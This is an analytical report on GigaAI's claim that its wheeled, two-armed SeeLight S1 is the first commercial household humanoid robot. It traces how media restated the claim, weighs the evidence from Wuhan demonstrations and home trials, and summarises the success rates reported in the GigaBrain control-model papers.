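# GigaAI's claim that SeeLight S1 is the first commercial household humanoid robot

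## SeeLight S1, its maker and what was claimed

SeeLight S1 is a household robot with two arms and a wheeled base. It takes commands in ordinary speech and is meant for cooking, laundry, tidying and similar chores. The Chinese company GigaAI unveiled it in Wuhan on 20 May 2026. According to eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* (2026), GigaAI describes it as China's first general-purpose household humanoid robot. In the three months after the unveiling, the company, Chinese state newspapers and foreign technology sites restated that claim in ways that changed its meaning, with some versions calling the robot a world first and others calling it a commercial product.

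Robots have been in private homes for years, and nearly all of them are vacuum cleaners. Vacuum cleaners dominate the world market for household robots, which the research firm LeadLeo put at about $41 billion in 2025, according to tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report. Several companies want to be first with a machine that has hands and could cook a meal and then fold the washing, because it would be a different sort of appliance.

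### The robot and its names

The robot's Chinese name is 拾光S1. English-language reports call it either SeeLight S1, the company's own brand name, or Shiguang S1, the romanised form. The Chinese name combines 拾 (to pick up) and 光 (light), and is a pun because it sounds exactly like the word for time. In *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), a promotional text published in August on the portal china.com (中华网), the brand's representatives say the name expresses a wish that families recover the time they spend on housework. In demonstrations people address the robot as Xiaoguang.

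Descriptions of SeeLight S1's body are short. A 28 May entry in TraeAI's *GigaBrain*, an automated digest of Chinese AI news, describes a wheeled chassis with humanoid arms. In June, a writer for the technology site Stuff looked for details such as the robot's weight and how much it can lift, but didn't find them. The only robot the writer found on GigaAI's website was the "extremely similar-looking" Maker H01, with no figures for weight, strength or capability. Maker H01 is an industrial model, which GigaAI introduced on 26 November 2025, according to Pandaily's *Giga Vision Secures USD 28 Million in Series A2 Funding*.

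GigaAI's plans for a successor suggest where SeeLight S1 falls short. The company scheduled SeeLight S2 for the third quarter of 2026, with a chassis 60% smaller in volume, 70% more battery life, 40% more reach, and batteries that a user can swap without switching the robot off. A summary of Machine Heart's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling* gives these figures only as percentages, without dimensions. GigaAI probably found the S1 chassis too big for Chinese kitchens and bathrooms, given how much smaller it plans to make the next one.

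### GigaAI and its partners in Hubei

Huang Guan founded GigaAI in 2023 and is its chief executive. Dou (2026) reports in *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months* that the firm is based in Beijing and that Huang previously led visual perception at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars. GigaAI's first products were world models for driving simulators, and the company says more than 30 carmakers and self-driving firms use them. It moved into robot bodies late in 2025. Between March and June 2026 it raised 3.5 billion yuan, about $518 million, in three rounds that lifted its valuation above 10 billion yuan. Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, had invested earlier, according to the headline of 香港商報's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026).

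The company names make reports difficult to check. GigaAI's Chinese name is written 極佳視界 in traditional-script papers and 极佳视界 on the mainland, and is romanised as Jijia Shijie. Pandaily translates it as Giga Vision. The exhibitor list of the World Robot Conference (WRC) gives the legal name, Beijing GigaAI Technology Co., Ltd. People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), a reprint from the state newspaper China Daily, names the firm behind the household trials in Wuhan as Hubei Giga World Robot Co. A personal news digest, *wuhan debuts shiguang s1 home humanoid robot* (2026), calls the same firm Hubei Jijia Shijie Robotics. Several unrelated companies also call themselves GigaAI, according to Stuff.

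Some foreign coverage named the wrong maker. Gizmochina (2026) credited the robot to "GigaBrain", GigaAI's control software, and Sharma repeated the mistake in an article for the gadget site Homecrux that cites Gizmochina. Kowal (2026) attributed the robot to AgiBot, an unrelated Chinese manufacturer, in *Chińczycy wiedzą, czego oczekujemy od robotów*, an article for the Polish technology site Chip. These errors make the articles poor evidence for what GigaAI claimed.

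Zhu Zheng, whom reporters quote most, is a co-founder and the chief scientist of GigaAI, and chief executive of the SeeLight brand. The August promotional text and *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), an article for the state newspaper Global Times, both give those titles. tech360.tv and eWeek shortened them to chief executive of GigaAI, which is Huang's post. Ye Yun, the other regular spokesman, is a partner and vice-president for research and development at the Wuhan company.

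GigaAI presented the robot together with the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre and the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance. The centre was already a customer, having received the first Maker H01 that GigaAI shipped, according to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries*. Huang Quanzhou, who runs operations at the centre, told China Daily that the planned household trial was a key transition from laboratories and factories to real households. He may be right, but his comment is not independent support, because the centre is GigaAI's partner and customer.

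### Some basic terms

GigaAI's announcements use some technical terms. Embodied AI is software that perceives and acts through a physical body, unlike a chatbot, which handles only text and images. A vision-language-action model is one way to build it: a neural network that takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements for the arms and wheels. GigaAI calls its models of this kind GigaBrain. *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base*, the company's page for a later model in the family, lists the Maker H01 among its test robots.

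A world model, by contrast, predicts how a scene will change, such as where a cup will end up if a gripper pushes it. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) introduces world models as groundwork for AI that can simulate the physical world. A robotics company can use such a model to generate training data or to evaluate a planned movement before the robot makes it. Throughout its publicity, GigaAI uses "Physical AGI" to name its goal, a general intelligence that works in the physical world as language models work on text. The term does not describe a current capability of the S1.

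The task success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task, as the test defines it. An intervention is any time a person has to help, correct, restart or take over from the robot. In remote operation, a person somewhere else controls some or all of the robot's movements. eWeek mentions a San Francisco start-up, Gatsby, whose service relies on remote workers to take over for the tricky parts. A video of a robot folding a shirt looks much the same whether or not a remote worker is controlling it.

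### The claim, from May to August

The launch claim is the narrowest of them, with four qualifiers: China's first, general-purpose, household, humanoid. eWeek attributed it to GigaAI on 25 May. tech360.tv had printed nearly the same words as fact on 22 May, without attribution. Both sites drew on the South China Morning Post, which drew on a 21 May article in Changjiang Daily, a Wuhan newspaper, so the English wording is at least two steps removed from the original speaker in Wuhan. Still, there is little reason to doubt that GigaAI made the claim, since the reports agree with each other and the company's later Chinese statements are no more modest.

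Within days, the claim widened from China to the world. According to the automated summary of Machine Heart's article, from late May, GigaAI presented SeeLight S1 as the "world's first robot operating in actual residential settings". Taken literally, this is clearly false, since robot vacuum cleaners already operate in homes, but the automated summary may have introduced the error. It still dates the wider claim to May, before the funding news that later accompanied it. TraeAI's entry of 28 May already includes a 100-unit order for real homes.

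The origin of "commercial" is less certain. Fast Company, an American business magazine, covered the robot in May, and humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China* relays its article. In that account, GigaAI "describes" the S1 as a "commercial robotic butler", but no speaker is named or quoted. Other details in the account had changed from earlier reports. In tech360.tv's version, Zhu hoped to bring the hardware cost below $14,700 by June 2027, while in humanoid.guide's, the robot reaches stores that month at about $15,000. humanoid.guide also places the first tests in employees' homes, as "internal testing", rather than in housing for workers in high-tech industries, and changes the founding year to 2025.

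eWeek's writer also used Fast Company's article, and quoted its sceptics, yet attributed to GigaAI only the general-purpose claim. There is a plausible source for the adjective, too. tech360.tv's summary of the South China Morning Post report opens with "commercial humanoid robots" as a label for the ones Chinese firms already place in factories, and further down it notes that no humanoid for household errands is commercially available. A journalist may have carried the word over from the factory robots to the butler. GigaAI itself may never have used it of the S1, and humanoid.guide's account does not call the butler the first of anything. "The first commercial household humanoid" therefore looks like a splice of two statements, one of which has no confirmed speaker.

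Chinese state media covered the S1 in June, shifting the emphasis from the type of robot to where it works. On 7 June Shen and Du, crediting the news site chinanews.com, introduced it as China's first general-purpose humanoid "which has entered real household scenarios on a trial basis". They also wrote that the first 100 robots were already being tested in households. But the scene they described took place in a model apartment of about 150 square metres, and Zhu told them that trials would open to real households in the third quarter. A day later, China Daily reported that the free trial of 100 robots was planned for the third quarter. eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) attributed the description "the country's first large-scale real-home trial" to Chinese media.

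The fullest Chinese text dates from 15 June, when GigaAI announced its third funding round of the year. In 智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), the report by the technology outlet Zhidongxi, three separate firsts concern the household business:

- 全球首个进入真实家庭的通用人形机器人, the world's first general-purpose humanoid robot to enter real homes;
- 国内首个真实家庭场景百台订单, China's first hundred-unit order for a real-home setting;
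- 国内首个家庭通用机器人品牌, China's first brand of general-purpose home robots.

The outlet printed these claims mostly in its own voice, but the article follows the company's account so closely, even calling its staff a dream team, that they are best read as GigaAI's wording. The second claim is easy to misread. It describes one order of a hundred units for use in a home setting, without identifying the buyer. Dou, reporting in English for the financial news service Yicai, wrote that the robot had received "about 100 orders", which sounds like a hundred customers.

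The article that makes these three claims also contains more than a dozen other firsts, for driving simulators, factory robots, training methods and leaderboard places. It says that GigaBrain-1, a model then still to come, would be the world's first foundation model built on the "dual pyramid" system, which is true by construction because GigaAI invented that system. With enough qualifiers, nearly any product is the first of its kind. The other firsts don't make the household claims false, but they do show that GigaAI uses the word "first" readily.

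The August version made the claim about the SeeLight brand instead of the robot. GigaAI had agreed to work with Red Star Macalline, a chain of furniture malls, on trials of robots that greet shoppers and show them around. The promotional text about the agreement calls SeeLight 首个在家庭场景中规模化运营的C端机器人品牌, the first consumer robot brand operated at scale in household settings. Much of the text is in the first person plural, so this version clearly comes from the company. "Consumer" (C端, trade shorthand for the consumer end of a market) is the closest these Chinese statements come to "commercial", but it describes the brand's intended customers and does not establish that any consumer has paid.

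### What a dropped word changes

Each qualifier in the launch claim excludes a group of rivals, so omitting a qualifier brings that group back into the comparison. Editors and translators dropped qualifiers freely, mostly, it seems, to save space. The headline of Diario del Pueblo's *El primer robot humanoide de uso general de China* (2026), in the Spanish edition of the People's Daily, left out "household", as did Shen and Du's English headline.

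| Wording | Where it appeared | Missing from the launch claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's first general-purpose household robot | Gizmochina, 21 May | humanoid | An earlier Chinese home robot of any shape that does many chores |
| China's first humanoid designed for family life | *wuhan debuts shiguang s1 home humanoid robot*, 25 May | general-purpose | An earlier Chinese home humanoid, however few its skills |
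| China's first general-purpose humanoid | Headlines of Shen and Du and Diario del Pueblo, 7 and 8 June | household | An earlier Chinese general-purpose humanoid in any workplace |
| The world's first general-purpose humanoid to enter real homes | 智东西, 15 June | in China | An earlier one at work in a home in any country |
| The first consumer robot brand operated at scale in household settings | 中华网, 25 August | in China, general-purpose, humanoid | Any large maker of robot vacuum cleaners |

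GigaAI's earlier robot, the Maker H01, contradicts the third wording. The company introduced the H01 six months before the S1, the two look almost the same, and Gasgoo's report calls the H01 a general-purpose robot. If the S1 is a humanoid, so is the H01, and the S1 cannot be China's first general-purpose humanoid. The last wording is also false if read literally, because it is not limited to robots with arms. GigaAI would presumably reply that it meant only those robots, and readers may have understood it that way.

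Dropping "in China" is the most consequential omission because companies elsewhere make similar claims. The Californian company 1X had already opened pre-orders for its home humanoid, NEO, with a $200 deposit, and it calls NEO the world's first consumer-ready humanoid, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. Each company chose the test that suited it, with 1X using "consumer-ready" and GigaAI using "to enter real homes".

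Adding "commercial", by contrast, makes the claim harder to satisfy, because the robot must have a customer. Without that word, a robot can be the first general-purpose humanoid in a home even if its maker pays for everything.

### Five questions, and the first of them

Anyone who wants to check the claim, in whichever version, has five things to find out:

1. Is SeeLight S1 a humanoid?
2. Is it general-purpose, meaning that one body with one set of software does many different chores, including in homes where nobody trained it?
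3. Does it work in real homes, where people live, or in show flats?
4. Is it commercial, meaning that someone pays for it under stated terms, and is that someone a household or an institution?
5. Did anyone else get there earlier?

Whether the SeeLight S1 is a humanoid depends mostly on how the word is used, and usage varies. In the looser sense, a humanoid is a robot with a human-like upper body, however it moves. Stuff uses the word this way when it calls the SeeLight S1 a "wheel-based humanoid". The stricter sense also requires legs, so a two-armed machine on wheels is a "semi-humanoid". heise online's *Chinese robot Astribot S1 performs household tasks* calls the Astribot S1, an earlier Chinese household robot of similar build, semi-humanoid, while New Atlas' *Humanoid homebot tackles impressive array of household chores* calls it humanoid. Some manufacturers distinguish between the two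 terms. In a July 2026 announcement, Pudu Robotics listed specialised, semi-humanoid and humanoid robots as three forms for three kinds of work.

GigaAI uses "humanoid" in the looser sense in its advertising. In August it launched Maker L01, which 香港商報 (the Hong Kong Commercial Daily) described as a general-purpose *bipedal* humanoid, an adjective that would be redundant if every humanoid had two legs. The June article on the funding round lists the S1 among the company's data-collecting equipment as a 轮臂机器人 (wheel-arm robot), but calls it a humanoid some paragraphs later.

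The SeeLight S1 is a humanoid in the sense that includes wheeled robots with human-like upper bodies. That usage is common enough that GigaAI is not misusing the word, though the claim fails if a humanoid must have legs. Under the looser definition, every earlier home robot with two arms and wheels also counts as a humanoid, including the Astribot S1.

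## Which chores the robot has been shown doing

GigaAI calls SeeLight S1 general-purpose, and its videos show the robot doing more than a dozen chores, from frying eggs to cleaning a toilet. A reporter who visited a Wuhan apartment on 5 June 2026 described fewer chores, in rooms where GigaAI had trained the robot.

### The chore lists

At the launch on 20 May, GigaAI told the press that the robot could fold clothes, cook, clear the dining table and chat with older people, Gizmochina reported. A photograph in Chen and Liu's *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (2026) shows it hanging out clothes at the event. A company video that tech360.tv described the same week showed more chores, and by June GigaAI had a promotional video following the robot through a full day in a household. According to a China Daily article reprinted by People's Daily Online, S1 makes the bed and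 breakfast, does the laundry and cleaning after the residents leave for work, and ends by feeding the fish and watering the plants. It also sanitises its hands with wet wipes after cleaning the toilet. This description overlaps so much with tech360.tv's that both may be of the same video.

The list of chores from Wuhan's Optics Valley apartments, a complex for high-tech workers, is plainer. S1 began tests there on 31 May, according to *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？* (房, 龙 and colleagues, 2026), an article for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. GigaAI supplied the article's photographs of the robot.

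| | Company videos, May and June | Demonstration, 5 June | Apartments, as listed in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Chopping vegetables, frying eggs, stir-frying tomatoes and eggs, warming bread, pouring milk | Fetching bread, heating chicken in a microwave | None |
| Table and kitchen | Putting food on the table | Clearing the table, loading a dishwasher | Fetching and putting away tableware, tidying the kitchen |
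| Laundry | Loading a washing machine, hanging out, folding | Emptying a dryer, folding, filling a wardrobe | Sorting and folding |
| Rooms | Making a bed, opening curtains, straightening a sofa and tea table, tidying a bathroom, cleaning a toilet | None | Putting things back in place on a table, carrying objects between rooms |
| Other | Feeding fish, watering plants | None | Keeping people company |

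Cooking is the most impressive chore in the videos, but it's missing from the July list, as are the bed and the toilet. The newspaper's list may be incomplete, so this doesn't prove that S1 can't cook. But at least one chore in the promotional video, feeding goldfish, was apparently still in training. On 5 June the project manager, Shang Dengke, said that the team was teaching the robot to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and tidy toys (武, 2026, *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验*, for the state agency China News Service). Three days later, China Daily described the video, including the fish feeding. The robot may have fed the fish once for the camera without being able to do it every day.

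The developers told 武 that the greater reach of the planned successor, SeeLight S2, would let it fetch objects from up to 2.2 metres and clean windows. The S1 probably can't do either chore.

### Breakfast in under eight minutes

The most detailed account of S1 doing chores comes from the model apartment in Wuhan. Wu asked it in person for bread and then for chicken wings heated in the microwave, and the robot had the food on the table less than eight minutes later. It is 1.67 metres tall, has grippers for hands, and rolls almost silently. It takes up less than a square metre of floor and runs for eight hours on a two-hour charge.

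Shen and Du, who relied on the news agency's website for the scene, add that two robots worked at the same time. One fetched and heated the food, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. The other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. The robots had learned these chores in less than a month of on-site training.

The two accounts differ on the command. In Shen and Du's version, somebody says "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast", and the robot has to work out what breakfast consists of. In 武's version, the person names both foods, their order and the appliance. 武 was in the room, so that version is safer to rely on. Even the shorter command would leave doubt about whether the robot worked out the meal itself, because a robot can learn to link the word "breakfast" to one practised routine.

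Eight minutes is slow compared with a person, but the robot could still be useful if the person can do something else meanwhile. Shen and Du mention much worse timings from users of robot housekeeping services, who waited more than five minutes for a robot to tidy four books and more than ten for it to fold one garment, and who saw it spill water when it reached for a mug. eWeek repeated these complaints as if they were about S1, but Shen and Du don't name the robot, and S1's free household trial had not begun. The complaints more likely came from a service like the one 梁 (2026) covered that same week in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*. The robot maker X Square (自变量) and the listings site 58.com charged 149 yuan for three hours of cleaning by a robot, which arrived with a human cleaner and an engineer. The complaints should not count against S1, and neither account gives its time per garment.

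### How to read a robot demonstration

A good demonstration proves that a robot can do a task at least once. Whether it proves more depends on facts that are usually off camera.

GigaAI's promotional video must contain cuts, since it runs from breakfast to dry laundry. Such editing is normal, but the stir-fry and the clean toilet could have been filmed on different days, and each could be the best of many takes. A cut can also hide a dropped plate or a person putting it back, and faster playback can hide hesitation. A single continuous shot would be much better evidence, especially with a clock or a moving person in it to reveal any change in speed. The June breakfast is also stronger evidence than the video, because a reporter gave the command and was there when the food arrived. 人民日报海外版's *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026) complained in November that launch events and concept videos had portrayed home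 robots as all-round butlers, and asked companies to disclose what their products can really do.

A robot that moves smoothly may still be operated by a person. In August, a Beijing Daily reporter visited a Beijing apartment where Shengshu Technology trains its models and watched a white robot scrub a cup fluently with a brush. A trainer sitting beside the robot was controlling it the whole time, according to 北京日报's *为了更好走进真实世界 机器人“安家”社区人才公寓* (2026). Human help can also be too brief to notice. When the Isaac 1, a home robot from the American start-up Weave Robotics, gets stuck on a garment, a remote specialist may take over for five to ten seconds, according to 爱范儿's *54000 元，买一个会叠衣服的机器人，值吗？* (2026).

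It is unclear whether a person was controlling S1. 武 writes that the robot completes its tasks independently, and neither account of the June demonstration mentions an operator. But neither account describes checking for one, such as by asking who else was connected to the robot or reading its control log.

S1 needed a lot of training for its chores. 武 reports that it could do seven subtasks by itself, including heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and wiping tables. Heating food has more than ten steps, such as grasping, opening and closing a door, and timing. Each step took more than a thousand rounds of training, so the whole chore took more than ten thousand. Some of those rounds may have taken place in simulation, which costs little. Heavy practice isn't a fault, since people practise too, but it matters how much of it the robot would have to repeat for a different microwave.

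Nobody has said how many attempts failed. This is probably the most serious gap, because even a small chance of error at each step makes a chore with many steps much more likely to fail. If heating food takes twelve steps, for example, and the robot gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole chore in 0.98¹², or about 78%, of attempts, assuming that the steps are independent and it can't recover from a mistake. At 95% per step, the figure falls to 54%. A visitor who sees one breakfast can't tell these two robots apart, and would need to see a surprising number of breakfasts to do so. Even a robot that fails one time in four would succeed every time in about one out of eighteen series of ten attempts.

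Reporters do see robots fail when they see enough of them. At the exhibition beside November's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, crowds in the hall spoiled a robot dog's demonstration of finding lost objects, and another robot stopped responding properly, according to 人民日报海外版's *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026). No comparable mishap appears in the accounts of S1, but with so few visits on record, that is little evidence of how often it fails.

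Shen and Du describe "on-site training", so the robots had practised in that room, among its cupboards and appliances.

Neither account of the breakfast says where the bread and chicken were at the start, or whether staff had put them there. Placing objects in advance can remove most of a chore's difficulty. Laundry folding, which robot companies often demonstrate, is an example. It is a good test of perception and handling because cloth changes shape whenever a robot touches it, and a dropped shirt is seldom damaged. But 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) points out that folding also lets the robot stay in one place while a person brings the clothes. GigaAI chose a fairly hard version by comparison, since its robot began at the dryer and finished at the wardrobe. However, some folding robots still fail with unfamiliar garments, and nobody has said whether the clothes in the dryer were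 new to S1.

### What GigaAI says the robot can do

GigaAI answers most of these doubts by saying that S1 understands what it is doing. Zhu Zheng, who heads the SeeLight brand, told Shen and Du that the robot "is not completing pre-written scripts" but perceives, understands and then acts. He said that humanoids that dance and turn somersaults on stage rely mainly on the "cerebellum", the part of the robot that coordinates movement, and that developers can train many of these skills in simulation with fairly mature methods. A household robot, he said, depends on the "brain", because it has to understand its surroundings, plan, carry out the plan and keep learning in homes that vary widely.

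Zhu's comparison of difficulty is fair. It agrees with Moravec's paradox, the old observation in AI research that problems like chess are often easier for machines than things any child can do, such as picking up a toy. Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University made the same point about household robots in the magazine Vista. But a demonstration can make preparing breakfast much more like a dance routine if the fridge, the chicken and the microwave are all where they were in training.

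The phrase "no scripts" also excludes less than it seems to. It means that the robot isn't following a fixed list of movements, but a person could still be controlling it remotely, or it could be using a neural network that works well in one kitchen and would fail in another.

Ye Yun, the research head of the Wuhan company, told China Daily that S1 keeps working until it finishes even when somebody deliberately disrupts it. He didn't describe the disruption, so the claim could cover anything from a nudged cup to an emptied cupboard. A reporter could test this in a minute by moving the bread while the robot is on its way, but neither account of the June visit mentions an attempt.

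He also claims that when furniture moves, the robot reinterprets its surroundings "in real time" and adjusts. 武's report describes a less automatic procedure. When S1 first enters a home, it scans the space, builds a three-dimensional map and identifies the furniture. If the layout changes later, the user tells S1 to relearn the environment, and it updates the map within a few minutes, without a visit from an engineer.

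Both accounts could be true. A robot may use its camera to steer around a misplaced chair and still need a new map after somebody moves the sofa. But the resident would then be doing part of the work by noticing the change, saying the right words and waiting, which Ye's comments in China Daily did not mention. A new map also helps the robot only with getting around. The robot could locate an unfamiliar dishwasher and still be unable to pull out its rack.

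### From one apartment to any home

The June demonstration gives some support to half of the "general-purpose" claim, that the same robot can do many different chores. Seven subtasks are a fair number, and they involve quite different objects, but two robots shared the work, one in the kitchen and one with the clothes. It is unclear from the accounts whether they ran the same software, or whether either could have done the other's job without a change of settings.

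The demonstration gives almost no evidence that the robot can do these chores in homes where nobody trained it. A neural network trained in one apartment can learn to rely on details particular to that apartment, such as the height of the microwave or the force needed to open its door. It may then fail in homes where those details differ, and a test in the original apartment wouldn't reveal this.

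Ye told 房 and colleagues that homes are hard for robots because the surroundings, the tasks and the family's habits all vary, and this is a good standard for judging the demonstration. As far as the accounts show, GigaAI had fixed the surroundings and the tasks in the model apartment in advance, and the accounts mention no family. Ye's solution is a foundation model (one large network trained on broad data) that adapts to each home without separate programming. That may well be the right approach, but training on site for up to a month is evidence that in June the S1 still needed help from its developers. The robot would be unsellable if it needed a month of training in every new home.

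The Optics Valley tests could be stronger evidence, since they involve more rooms and more time. But flats in one complex probably share much of their layout and many of their fittings, so testing a hundred robots there would not be the same as testing them in a hundred different homes. 房 and colleagues similarly write that there is a long way to go from a few tasks in one community to thousands of households. Liu Shaoshan, who directs embodied-AI research at a Shenzhen institute, told 人民日报海外版 in November that nobody can train a separate system for every household, and that adapting quickly to new tasks matters more than the number of skills.

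Later news from the apartments adds little. In its August promotional text, carried by 中华网, GigaAI says that S1 has started working in real home settings there, and that it wants to put a robot in the customer's living room rather than have one perform on a stage. The text does not give the number of chores, homes or failures. GigaAI also announces new work for S1, greeting and guiding shoppers in furniture malls, which needs hardly any of the skills shown in the breakfast demonstration.

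Other companies have shown robots doing similar chores but claimed less for them. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, a robot from Spirit AI (千寻智能) was told to tidy the living room, and it put a cola in the fridge and a bowl in the dishwasher. Staff from Spirit AI and another exhibitor, Fourier, told the business outlet Yicai that the chores on their stands were only demonstrations and that their companies were not yet considering home use (胡, 2026, *机器人进家*).

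A convincing test of S1 would take place in homes its developers had never seen. GigaAI's staff could let the robot map each home as usual, then leave. The residents would choose chores from a range the company had announced beforehand, and the robot would have to use their dishes, clothes and appliances. An observer would count every attempt, including abandoned ones, and record each time a person intervened, in the room or remotely. The results should include chores the robot can't do at all, because reporting only successes would be as selective as a promotional video.

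Tests with some of these features already exist. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, reported in September that its robot completed about 56% of whole tasks in 30 unseen homes. In December another American company, Sunday, published results from 20 homes that were new to its robot Memo, which had no extra training there. Over several weeks Memo carried out 121 folding tasks with 1,860 garments and worked without remote operation for 99.8% of the task time, according to 周 (2026) in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. These are the company's own figures, and the 99.8% doesn't measure how many tasks Memo did properly. A general-purpose robot would need to work in unfamiliar homes and do many different chores. Memo's test is evidence of the first ability, which S1's demonstration leaves open, but not of the second, because Memo only folded laundry. Commenters online asked whether folding was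 its only skill, and whether it could iron or make a bed.

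## How the control software works and how often it succeeds

GigaAI's publicity for SeeLight S1 contains no success rates. Its researchers have published success rates in three papers on GigaBrain, the company's family of vision-language-action models, but they tested the models on other robots. Of those robots, the Maker H01 is the most similar to the S1. On it, the newest model completed about 74% of attempts at tasks it had practised, and about 13% without practice and in unfamiliar settings.

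### Which model the S1 runs

It is unclear which version of GigaBrain controls SeeLight S1. In June, 智东西 described both the robot and the models without connecting the two. The GigaBrain-0.7 paper includes leaderboard snapshots from 15 August, so the breakfast demonstration of 5 June probably ran on an older model. GigaAI may have updated its robots since then.

None of the three papers tests the S1. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun et al., 2026) lists 16 types of robot in its training data. The S1 isn't among them, but the H01 is, and it supplied 44% of the real-robot frames. Three of the paper's authors, Zhu Zheng, Ye Yun and Shang Dengke, have spoken to reporters about the S1, so the same people work on the model and the robot. The H01 results are therefore the best available guide to the S1, but a rough one, because success depends heavily on the robot's body. After training for the task, GigaBrain-0.7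 sorted cubes correctly in 95% of attempts with AgileX's low-cost PiPER arms, but in only 41.7% with the H01.

GigaAI had promised a larger upgrade, GigaBrain-1, for the third quarter of 2026. It released GigaBrain-0.7 in that quarter and, judging by the version number, seems to regard it as a step towards GigaBrain-1. It is unclear whether GigaBrain-1 has since been released. According to 智东西, a later model, GigaBrain-3, will train on a million hours of recorded actions, about 27 times as much as GigaBrain-0.7 used.

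### GigaBrain-0: training on generated video

A vision-language-action model learns mainly from demonstrations, in which a person guides a robot through a task while cameras and sensors record it. Recording is slow and expensive, and the recordings tend to come from the same few rooms. In *GigaBrain-0*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to get more variety out of each recording with a world model called GigaWorld.

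GigaWorld takes a real video of a robot at work, extracts the depth and the outlines of objects, and generates about ten new versions with different materials, colours and lighting. The movements stay the same, so the original record of the robot's actions still matches the new videos. GigaWorld can also re-render a scene from another camera angle, make simulated scenes look realistic, and replace the hands in first-person videos of people with robot arms. The team filters the results for quality, because objects in generated videos can change shape or move impossibly.

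The team's most useful experiment for judging a household robot tested laundry folding. The researchers trained the model on 50 real demonstrations of folding white garments, then had it fold ten garments of different colours and textures five times each. With the real demonstrations alone, it performed poorly on the new garments. When generated video made up 90% of the training samples, it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. In similar tests, success rates were above 90% with bowls in new positions and above 80% with cameras at new angles.

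Colour, position and viewpoint all differ between homes, so these experiments are evidence for GigaAI's approach. But they changed only one of these at a time, in tasks for which the robot already had demonstrations. A new home changes all three at once and adds appliances that the robot has never handled.

The paper's main comparison covers six tasks on PiPER arms and the G1, a wheeled robot from AgiBot: folding laundry, preparing paper towels, clearing a table, making a drink from powder, and moving boxes and laundry baskets. GigaBrain-0 outperformed π0, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, on all six. The lead was 30 percentage points in folding and 10 in the paper-towel and moving tasks. The comparison is fair in that both models trained on the same demonstrations, between 100 and 489 for each task, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts.

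A small version of the model runs on a computer suitable for mounting in a robot. It takes 0.13 seconds to produce a set of movements, compared with 1.28 seconds for π0, and both cleared a table in 80% of attempts. A home robot with such a model could keep working if its internet connection failed.

### GigaBrain-0.5M\*: learning from its own attempts

A well-known weakness of copying demonstrations is that the model gets few examples of how to recover from mistakes, such as dropping a shirt, because demonstrators rarely make them. A small error can then put the robot in a position its training never covered, where another error is more likely.

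Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.5M*, addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying a task and receiving a score. Their method has four stages:

1. A world model trains on about 4,000 hours of robot recordings to predict both the next images and the time left until the task is complete.
2. The control model trains with those predictions as extra input.
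3. The robot attempts the task, and a person takes over when it gets stuck.
4. Both models train again on the new recordings, including the person's corrections, and the cycle repeats.

The score works like a clock. Each time step costs one point, a successful finish costs nothing more, and a failure costs a large penalty. The value of a situation, *v*, is the score that the world model expects from there on, so a task with 200 steps to go has a value of about −200. The method rates a stretch of movement by its advantage, *A*. Leaving out a factor that discounts later points slightly, this is:

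*A* = (points during the stretch) + *v*(after) − *v*(before)

Suppose ten steps take the robot from a value of −200 to −180. The advantage is −10 − 180 + 200 = 10, so the robot made more progress than expected. If the shirt tangles and the value falls to −230, the advantage is −40. During training, the researchers label each stretch as good or not according to whether its advantage, *A*, exceeds a threshold. In use, they always set the label to "good", which makes the model produce the kind of movement that went better than expected in training.

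GigaAI's claim that the model succeeds nearly 100% of the time on long, difficult tasks comes from this work. Wang and colleagues report near-perfect success on three tasks: packing boxes, making espresso and folding laundry. On the first two, their method beat an earlier one from Physical Intelligence by about 30 points. They trained the model on each task. They don't say how many attempts it made, and they cite videos on their website as evidence of reliability. The result shows that GigaAI can make a robot very good at a chosen task when people spend time correcting it, but not that a robot would do as well on chores in general.

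Outside benchmarks for long tasks have produced lower figures. On 2 December, *75.7%！清华系具身大脑公司拿下 LADDER-Lite 最高公开成绩* (齐, 2026) reported that PoliAct, a model from another Chinese company, had the highest public score so far on one of these benchmarks, LADDER-Lite, at 75.7%.

### GigaBrain-0.7: three systems and one instruction

GigaBrain-0.7 divides the work among a planner, a predictor and a controller, in that order. Ye, Sun and colleagues call these System 2, System 3 and System 1, respectively. One instruction the paper uses as an example is "hang the item on the hanger".

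The planner is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). From the camera image and the instruction, it generates a short description of the scene, for example that there are hats and bags, and then the next small task, such as "pick up the red hat".

The predictor is a world model with 5 billion parameters, built on a newer version of GigaWorld. It receives that job, the current image and the positions of the robot's joints. It then generates a short video of what should happen next and passes on the last frame, which would presumably show the hat in the gripper. It also estimates how much of the job is complete. During training, each stretch of movement gets a 1 if that estimate rises and a 0 if it doesn't.

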